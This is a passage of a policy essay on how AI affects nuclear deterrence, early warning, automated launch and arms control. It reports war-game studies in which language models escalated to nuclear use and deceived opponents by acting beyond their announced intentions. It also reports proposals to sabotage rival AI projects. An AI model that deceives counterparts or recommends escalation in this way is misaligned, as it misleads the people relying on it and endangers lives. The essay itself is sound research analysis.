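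There are several other explanations for China's buildup. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that Xi Jinping's motives are largely political, and that Xi expects a bigger arsenal to make the United States accept China's rise. China may want to discourage the United States from fighting for Taiwan, or have more options if it does. China has also grown much richer and can now afford weapons its armed forces may have wanted for years. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars as well as more strategic ones. China would not need tactical weapons just to retaliate against American cities.

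The timing also fits the fear explanation poorly. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and its submarine missiles had become accurate enough to threaten silos by 2017, but outside analysts found China's new silo fields only in 2021. China may have needed the intervening years to develop missiles and produce material for warheads, or the decision may have had to wait for Xi, who took power in 2012. Golden Dome can't have started the build-up, because Trump ordered it in 2025. The recent leap in AI can't have started it either, because China was digging the silos before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

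Fear of American counterforce and missile defence is probably much of the reason China wanted a larger force that it could launch more quickly. That fear doesn't explain the tactical weapons well, and AI was at most a small part of it. The build-up is therefore good evidence that governments respond to a threat before anyone has shown that it would work, but weak evidence about fear of AI in particular.

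### Attacking a rival's AI project

A government that fears what a rival's AI might do in five years has a reason to stop its development now. Doing so by force would be a preventive attack, which aims to keep a rival from growing stronger, rather than a pre-emptive one, which aims to forestall an imminent attack. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the main dangers of an AI race and describes it as especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others.

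Suppose a government thinks that a rival's AI project has a 30 per cent chance of leaving the government defenceless, a loss it rates at 100. Bombing the data centres would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by 15. If the bombing carried a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear war, also rated at 100, it would add an expected loss of 10, so it would be worthwhile on this crude measure. But the rival could rebuild. If the attack reduced the danger only from 30 to 25 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by 5 while still adding 10, and would no longer be worthwhile.

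In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed turning this incentive into a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, describes the proposal in *Refining MAIM*: the United States and China would each limit dangerous AI development at home and threaten to sabotage it abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models and, in extreme cases, ends with destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally the threat alone would deter countries from provocative projects.

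Tan's model suggests why a separate threat might be necessary. Retaliation deters a nuclear attacker because the attacker can avoid it by waiting. But if a badly designed AGI would ruin everyone, a country that waits still suffers the disaster when its rival goes ahead. The harm *D* is then the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the prize only has to reach *I*/π to justify deploying the AGI, where π is now the chance that it is safe. With *I* at 1 and π at 0.5, a prize of 2 is enough, compared with 102 for the nuclear strike.

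In Tan's model, a large enough penalty on only the country that deploys would restore deterrence. Sabotage could be such a penalty. But Tan assumes that the race has begun and that the rival will not stop. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts earlier, when both countries can still choose whether to race. In that model, they can keep cooperating if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

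Critics of MAIM doubt that countries could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's creators underestimate how hard it is to track a rival's progress by monitoring its chips, computing power and data centres. The rapid improvement in OpenAI's models in 2026 supports this objection, since satellites cannot detect better training methods. According to MIRI, MAIM also depends on a stage of development that rivals can recognise and interrupt in time. Rivals that misjudge the timing could attack a harmless project, or wait so long that the country they attack may already have what they feared.

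Another objection is that MAIM could come to depend on a threat that its target might not believe. *Against racing to AGI* argues that once countries have secured their AI projects against hacking, only physical attacks would still threaten them. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, and might also hit computers that its armed forces use.

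Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the coercion comes from the country seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. It concedes that few governments now see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predicts that this will change. Both sides in a crisis could believe they were acting in self-defence, which would make the crisis more dangerous.

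The proposal is designed for two great powers. A small nuclear power would probably have fewer ways to sabotage an American or Chinese project, so it might have little to threaten with except its nuclear weapons. Carrying out that threat would be almost suicidal, and the threat would be hard to believe while the danger from AI was still hypothetical. Other researchers look for ways to reduce the incentive to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that sabotage would achieve less. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint.

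### Does uncertainty make leaders more careful?

Horowitz doubts that frightened governments will behave as recklessly as many accounts assume. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work. War plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat, so a faster war need not undermine deterrence. An attack on mobile launchers could go wrong in so many ways that an attacker would probably hesitate.

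But uncertainty affects the two sides differently. If nobody knows whether a first strike would have a 50 or a 90 per cent chance of success, a cautious attacker will assume 50 and, by Tan's formula, would need a prize worth 102 to strike. A cautious defender will assume 90 and worry that a prize worth 12 would be enough. The defender may then disperse its missiles or delegate launch authority to guard against an attack that its rival is not considering. Caution could therefore make an accidental war more likely, even as it makes a deliberate first strike less likely.

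History gives some support to both views. No country has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, even with a large advantage. But in 1983 Soviet leaders feared an attack that the United States was not planning, and peace depended partly on a Soviet officer who doubted a warning from his own equipment.

Geist and Lohn's participants expected the danger to be greatest just after AI gained a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. It might then fade as people learned what the technology could do. A defender confident that it could fool the enemy's software might also stop worrying, even if the software kept improving. Horowitz similarly expects armed forces to trust AI too much at first, then too little, and to judge it correctly only with experience. That is reassuring if they gain the experience in peacetime, but with AI improving as fast as it did in 2026, they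 may always be using systems too new to have been through a crisis.

Horowitz concludes that nuclear powers confident in their second strike will probably avoid the riskiest uses of AI, because they have little to gain. Countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to let machines help them respond in time. He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet of what they will do.

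## What happens when AI advises on or automates nuclear decisions?

A government that expects to lose its weapons in an enemy's first strike may have only minutes to decide whether to fire them. AI could help it judge whether an attack is real, recommend what to do, or launch the weapons without waiting for an order. The table separates these uses.

| Use of AI | Where things stand in 2026 | Possible benefit | Main danger |
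|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | American systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and the United States is modernising its command system | Fewer false alarms, and faster confirmation of real attacks | Officers trust a machine that is wrong |
| Advice to leaders | The Pentagon uses AI for planning and intelligence analysis, including against Iran | More options and more time to consider them | The advice changes with the wording of the question |
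| Automatic launch | The Soviet Union built the partly automatic Perimeter system; seven of the nine nuclear-armed states now say humans will decide | An enemy gains less by killing the leaders | A fault could start a war |

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. It could make early warning more accurate, but the systems could fail, and people could rely on them too much. They now find that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect the command system from hackers. Scharre and Depp also welcome China's 2024 agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons, but only as a first step.

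The Pentagon's priorities make an AI-driven launch unlikely for now. But a nuclear crisis would probably begin in a conventional war, which AI already helps to plan.

### Early warning and the Petrov false alarm

In September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov rejected the warning because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, ground radars had detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of missile engines.

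An early-warning system can raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive) or miss a real attack (a false negative). AI might reduce both errors by comparing far more data than a person could in a few minutes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how these systems process information, verify it and present it to officials.

A better system could also make its operators less careful. People tend to defer to computers that are usually right, a habit known as automation bias. Suppose an old warning system gives ten false alarms a decade and officers reject 95 per cent of them. On average, 0.5 false alarms per decade reach the country's leaders. A new AI system gives only one false alarm a decade, but officers have come to trust it and have only a 40 per cent chance of rejecting it. Leaders then receive an average of 0.6 false alarms per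 decade, slightly more than before, even though the new system produces a tenth as many.

Engineers can't train an AI warning system on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. They have to use simulations, missile tests and data from ordinary days. If the system ran for 10,000 ordinary days without a false alarm, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the false alarm rate was below about three per 10,000 days. That could still mean one false alarm about every nine years, and a crisis might produce signals that ordinary days don't.

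AI could also undermine the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. But if the same software interprets data from both, and each day has a one in 100,000 chance of misreading both, false confirmations become about 11 times as common.

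The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A modern model could process much more information and still mislead its users if they fed it selective data.

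### Payne's simulated crises

VRYAN produced an estimate, but language models can also recommend a response and argue for it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

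One imaginary state had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 but a larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Twelve games also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

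At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out strategic war. Gemini chose it in one, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents turned it into an all-out attack.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats or strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions.

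The models also deceived each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built trust. But 60 to 70 per cent of its actions around the nuclear threshold went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time at any level, so its opponents trusted it less.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than any other model's. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, largely because its restraint became predictable to them. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these games, its opponent noted GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before the final nuclear attack. A government that tested this model only in crises without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it was.

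Some of the escalation came from the design of the game. A LessWrong essay, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that there were 46 accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. It adds that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in no more than 11 per cent of its actions. The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once.

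The rules also encouraged the models to strike. In the scenario where Gemini launched its attack, the instructions said that whoever struck first would probably "survive and dominate". Under the published rules, a game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn, so a side that launched one alone could win. Payne's game therefore left out most of what makes a small arsenal a deterrent. It is useful evidence of how the models bargain and deceive, but weak evidence of whether an opponent's secure second-strike capability would restrain them.

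### Asking the same question five times

Other researchers have tested single decisions instead of long games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

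In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

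Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games that long would include at least one. The rest probably reflects the rules, since the benchmark had no territory to gain or contest to win.

The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model has a one in five chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a particular crisis, and five staff officers each ask it separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will get that recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model agrees.

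The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences about danger did. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because some countries plan to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. But they had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers. If American officials used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour and it exaggerated the danger, the prediction could strengthen their case for striking first.

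### What can the games show about states?

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did a third. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a game where the opponent could not retaliate and a launch always won.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | Conditions | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions, with nothing to win | Under 2% of answers |
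| Payne, no deadline | Long games that reward escalation | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same rules, but defeat is close | Every game |
| Touchent | A launch brings certain victory without retaliation | 93–100% of answers |

The same model can look cautious in one test and reckless in another, so none of these figures measures a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons. Results can even vary with the language used. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

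People also behave differently in war games than in real crises. Schwartz and Horowitz cite games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command system also launched a nuclear attack. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Unlike players, real leaders would risk their own lives and their families, and would have to persuade others to carry out the order.

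Simulations can therefore reveal faults in an AI adviser, such as inconsistency or a dangerous response to deadlines, but not how likely a government is to follow its advice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, and those may behave better or worse. A military version with its own instructions and secret data would need separate testing.

### Are automated threats more believable?

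A leader might also want a machine to make launch decisions because its lack of judgement could frighten an opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash. Schelling called this kind of move a commitment. Handing the launch decision to a computer could serve the same purpose, because the computer would carry out the threat even if doing so had become suicidal.

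Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read that Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened a nuclear attack if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, humans kept control of the launch, and in the other, AI would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both.

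In the first experiment, making the threat explicit increased the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it, from 35 to 56 per cent. It also reduced support for using missiles and aircraft from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows the further effect of automating an explicit threat.

| Sample | Believed chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Believed chance of accidental nuclear use |
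|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, compared with 11% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The second experiment used milder wording that omitted the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The politicians thought Russia was about 39 per cent likely to carry out either threat, yet they were slightly less willing to defy the automated one, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

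The experiments also made automation unusually easy to believe. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real opponent might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a probability *b* that the launch is truly automatic, in which case the machine would fire with probability *m*. Otherwise the leader would fire with probability *h*. The threat then has a credibility of

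*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *h*.

If *m* is 95 per cent and *h* is 10 per cent, the threat is 95 per cent credible to an opponent who is certain that the launch is automatic. If the opponent thinks there is only a one in five chance that it is automatic, the threat's credibility drops to 27 per cent. To raise it, the leader would have to let the opponent inspect the system, which might also show the opponent how to disable it.

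The threat in the experiments protected an invasion, but most real proposals would automate retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version of Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automatic launch and worry that a government could use it for blackmail.

### The attraction for a small power

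Automatic retaliation would appeal most to a government that expects its enemy to kill its leaders first. Suppose South Korea has a 60 per cent chance of killing North Korea's leaders before they can order a launch. If some missiles survive and nobody else can fire them, the chance of retaliation is 40 per cent. A machine that would fire in 90 per cent of the cases where the leaders are killed would raise it to 94 per cent. Killing Kim Jong Un would then do little to protect Seoul. The United States would gain much less from such a machine, because its submarines and spare command posts already make killing its leaders unlikely to prevent retaliation.

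A North Korean system for automated retaliation would have to recognise an attack. The Soviet system, Perimeter, looked for nuclear explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, then checked whether it could still reach the Soviet leadership. South Korea plans to use conventional missiles, which would leave no radiation and might barely register on a seismometer. A North Korean system would therefore have to rely more on lost contact with the capital as a sign of attack, but a flood, a power cut or a foreign hacker could also cut contact.

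If the system had a one in 1,000 chance per day of firing by mistake, the risk would be about 3 per cent over a 30-day crisis and 31 per cent over a year. A sensible leader would keep it switched off in peacetime, but then it would not protect against a surprise attack. Switching it on in a crisis, like dispersing missiles, could look like preparation for war.

Officers with standing orders to retaliate could provide much of the same protection as an automated system, and one of them might question a false alarm, as Petrov did. A dictator who doubts their loyalty may prefer a machine, but he would then have to trust the engineers who built it.

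## What could states do to keep deterrence stable?

A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has the most reason to automate launches, delegate the authority to order them, or fire early. It can try to make its forces harder to destroy, but a small power may not have the money. Alternatively, its rivals can agree not to threaten those forces, though a stronger country may see no reason to do so.

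### What a state can do alone

| Measure | Cost to a small power | Effect on a rival |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of launcher | High, since each kind needs its own factory, crews and flight tests | Alarming if the new weapons would also be good for a first strike |
| Decoys and camouflage | Low, except for sealed tunnels | Mostly calming, but the arsenal may look larger than it is |
| Defended patrol areas for submarines | Very high | Mixed |
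| Reviews of the command system | Low in money, high in secrecy | Calming |

A country can make its arsenal more likely to survive a first strike, without adding warheads, by spreading it across more types of platform. Suppose it has 60 missiles of one type, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its enemy has found a way to locate and destroy every missile of that type. The chance that at least one survives is about 80 per cent. If the country instead has 30 missiles of each of two types, and the enemy needs a separate breakthrough for each, with an independent 20 per cent chance of having made it, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

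A second type of missile launcher can be very expensive. In 2015 Britain estimated that four new missile submarines would cost £31 billion, more than North Korea's economy produces in a year. North Korea tried a cheaper option in 2021, when it fired missiles from railway wagons.

China's experience shows how rivals may react to a nuclear build-up. China is expanding its arsenal and, as Wu (2025) notes in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, has reportedly tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit. American military leaders called the build-up "a strategic breakout", and Washington is debating whether it needs more warheads to deter China and Russia at once. Other countries worry about the orbital weapon, because it could sharply reduce warning time, and about the DF-26 missile, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A small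 power could try to avoid this reaction by choosing weapons poorly suited to a first strike, such as single-warhead missiles too inaccurate to destroy silos.

Decoys threaten nobody, but they can encourage a rival to build more weapons. If a country has 50 launchers and 100 convincing decoys, a rival that wants two warheads for each target will plan for 300 warheads instead of 100. The country could declare how many launchers are real without revealing which ones. Around 1980, the United States planned to do this with its MX missile. It would have hidden 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters and opened the shelters from time to time so that Soviet satellites could check the number.

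Few small powers can afford to defend a patrol area for submarines, and such defences can also alarm other countries. If China tried to keep foreign vessels out of the South China Sea, its neighbours would probably see this as expansion, even if the aim was to protect its nuclear submarines. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Rose Gottemoeller also considers electronic countermeasures and interference with an attacker's command systems. Interfering with command systems would be the most alarming of these measures, because it could look like the start of a first strike.

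Rivals should welcome fail-safe reviews more than any other measure. These are independent checks for ways an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised person could cause a nuclear launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also argues that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person relies on AI for information or has no time to question it. This concern is already practical, because in March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "integral" to his command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

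The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, suggests testing how people and AI perform together and how the software behaves when an enemy tries to fool it. It also suggests starting with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance and finding weaknesses in a country's own networks, and preventing AI from gradually taking on more sensitive work. One panellist argued that slow decisions can be useful because they give diplomats time to calm a crisis.

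A review costs far less than a submarine, but leaders have to let experts look for faults in their most secret system. A review would be especially valuable in North Korea, which has threatened an automatic strike, but Kim Jong Un is unlikely to allow one.

### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about human control. The two leaders did not define human control or say how either country could verify that the other was maintaining it.

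France and Britain have promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This is broader than the American and Chinese statement because "informing" could cover early warning and advice as well as the launch order.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted in December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not legally binding and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did the United States, Britain and France, whose pledges it cited. China did not vote against it, but RSIS's *Global Governance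 of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After the two met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), this would cover conventional war too, but neither government has explained how it will work. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the conference (WGAU,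 *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

Governments find it easy to disavow letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has formally renounced it, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. These states also have not promised to keep AI out of early warning, targeting or advice to leaders.

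A rival could not easily verify such a commitment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used neutron measurements to tell the banned SS-20 from the similar but permitted SS-25. No comparable instrument can show whether a person or a program makes a decision, and engineers could change the program after the inspectors leave.

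Human control also doesn't protect the weapons from attack. The United States could use AI to find every Chinese launcher and still keep its promise, as long as the president gave the order to attack them.

### Could an agreement protect the weapons themselves?

Gottemoeller suggests that nuclear states could declare each other's second-strike forces off limits as targets, exchange information to make those forces more predictable, or limit threatening weapons and technologies. She thinks the stronger countries will eventually want such agreements to protect themselves. In 2021 she expected the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose the ability to hide their weapons at roughly the same time, in 20 to 25 years. But if American submarines stay hidden, as Sanchez and Stefanick expect, the United States will have much less reason to bargain. Pakistan and North Korea could also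 become vulnerable long before any of the five.

India and Pakistan already have a narrow off-limits agreement. They have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The promise covers reactors and fuel plants but not missile bases. A promise not to target missiles would be hard to verify because crews can retarget modern missiles within minutes, so Gottemoeller would pair it with limits that other countries can check.

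**Submarine tracking.** States could agree on keep-out zones, which would bar foreign attack submarines and other submarine hunters from an agreed patrol area. The Soviet Union proposed such zones during the Cold War, but the United States refused. Patrol aircraft and surface ships would be fairly easy to spot, but the most dangerous intruder would be a submarine quiet enough to escape notice. If the defender had a one in five chance of detecting each intrusion, it would have an 89 per cent chance of catching a rival that entered ten times a year at least once. But it would have only a one in five chance of catching a rival that stayed out in peacetime and entered once, just before an attack.

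The United States would also have reason to refuse a zone in the South China Sea because it could shelter Chinese warships as well as missile submarines in a conventional war over Taiwan. A promise not to follow missile submarines out of port in peacetime would be a smaller concession, and the United States might accept one if its own submarines gained the same protection. Britain and France would benefit most, since each may have only one missile submarine at sea.

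Limits on missile defence are easier to verify. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100, and satellites could photograph the large radars and fixed launch sites. Interceptors in orbit would be harder to count because they might resemble communications satellites. Countries would probably have to ban flight tests or let inspectors examine satellites before launch.

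A cap on orbital interceptors could be high enough to interest Washington. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that about 5,600 interceptors in orbit could cover four fast-burning North Korean missiles, but could engage only about 23 of the 110 missiles in one Chinese silo field. A cap at that level would allow a defence against North Korea while leaving most of China's deterrent intact. The United States might accept it in return for limits on Chinese warheads, especially if larger constellations proved unaffordable. North Korea would gain nothing from the cap, which is partly why the United States might agree to it.

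**Space sensors.** The United States would be much less willing to limit satellites, because it uses them for conventional war, early warning and checking treaties. Other countries could count the satellites but could not verify how software analysed the images. Arms control can also make nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack. Cold War treaties banned interference with the satellites that verified them, and also banned concealment that would defeat verification. Gottemoeller suggests extending the protection to newer sensors, which would help inspectors but could also protect satellites that track mobile launchers. Such a rule would need to allow netting, decoys and covered roads, because these are a small power's cheapest defences.

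A more speculative proposal is to build restrictions into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with an extra processor that could let others verify what the chip has done or will do. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such guarantees could support strategic stability, among other uses. If rivals did not trust one design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Countries would also have to monitor factories, track chips and look for secret data centres.

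In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, inspectors might examine one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat used 1,000 compromised chips, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. If the cheat needed only ten, the chance would be 1 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even a few compromised chips could allow forbidden uses of a finished model. Their system could therefore help to prevent the secret training of large models, but not necessarily the use of small ones to find missile launchers in existing images. It would also have to distinguish a forbidden search for nuclear launchers from a permitted search for conventional ones.

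A country leading in AI might accept such limits if it expected to lose its lead or feared sabotage. Aarne and Petrie say that countries outside the two main blocs could also trust the design, as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. North Korea could hardly trust the blocs not to collude, since the United States and China might both prefer North Korea to be easier to disarm.

### Would China agree?

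Perry World House argues that AI offers an opening for new agreements where traditional arms control has stalled. It doubts that the traditional model, built for two superpowers, can work for three nuclear peers, but thinks widespread concern about AI has already produced modest progress. It accepts that rapid change and the role of private companies make agreements harder, but thinks these obstacles are overstated. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so an agreement might stay relevant for years. Commercial testing standards are also partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than secret military ones.

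This argument is convincing for early warning and command systems, where countries share an interest in avoiding mistakes. It is weaker for software that finds missiles, because the country with the better software gains an advantage by using it. A small change in that software could also matter long before an armed force had reorganised around AI.

Wu's account helps explain why China might accept a promise of human control but refuse broader talks. His *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) describes a Chinese tradition that puts military capability and secrecy ahead of reassurance. China came to see arms control as a tool that stronger countries used to hold it back. When it signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests, and the United States had carried out 1,050. A promise of human control does not require China to give up weapons or reveal where they are.

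Wu thinks China should now place more value on reducing risks, for example by giving notice of missile launches. But he says Chinese strategists are unlikely to see this as a shared interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He wants Washington to openly accept mutual vulnerability and restrain its offensive weapons and missile defences. A commentary from UTS (2025) similarly concludes from China's 2025 white paper on arms control that Beijing mainly wants to make deterrence with the United States more equal.

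If Wu is right, China's build-up could eventually make talks easier by giving its leaders more confidence. But AI could keep delaying this, since each improvement in tracking or missile defence would give those leaders a new reason to doubt their deterrent. Wu's approach would also require the United States to show restraint without knowing how large China's arsenal will become. Informal talks between officials and scholars would be an easier first step. The Pentagon stopped supporting them in 2019 because official talks had made no progress, although Wu says such meetings had helped to train China's arms control specialists.

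### Should the United States keep its counterforce options?

Many American strategists would reject the restraint Wu asks for. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) argues that a "full toolbox" of conventional and nuclear options helps leaders deter aggression and, if necessary, manage escalation. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) wants to judge American forces by standards that include flexible response, reassurance of allies, deliberate ambiguity and insurance against surprise. A promise never to target Chinese second-strike forces would reduce flexibility and ambiguity. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options that advantage us".

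Limited options do not require a disarming strike, however. A president who wanted to answer the use of one nuclear weapon with a few would not need to know where every Chinese submarine was. The United States could keep these options and still accept a cap on orbital interceptors or a ban on following submarines from port. Giving up the ability to find mobile launchers would be harder, because the same sensors would guide conventional attacks. Supporters of damage limitation would also object to any cap that left more American cities exposed, because they think reducing that danger makes American promises to allies more believable.

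States may also support an agreement because they want to guard against surprise. American planners, for example, cannot be sure that the next breakthrough will expose Chinese launchers rather than American submarines.
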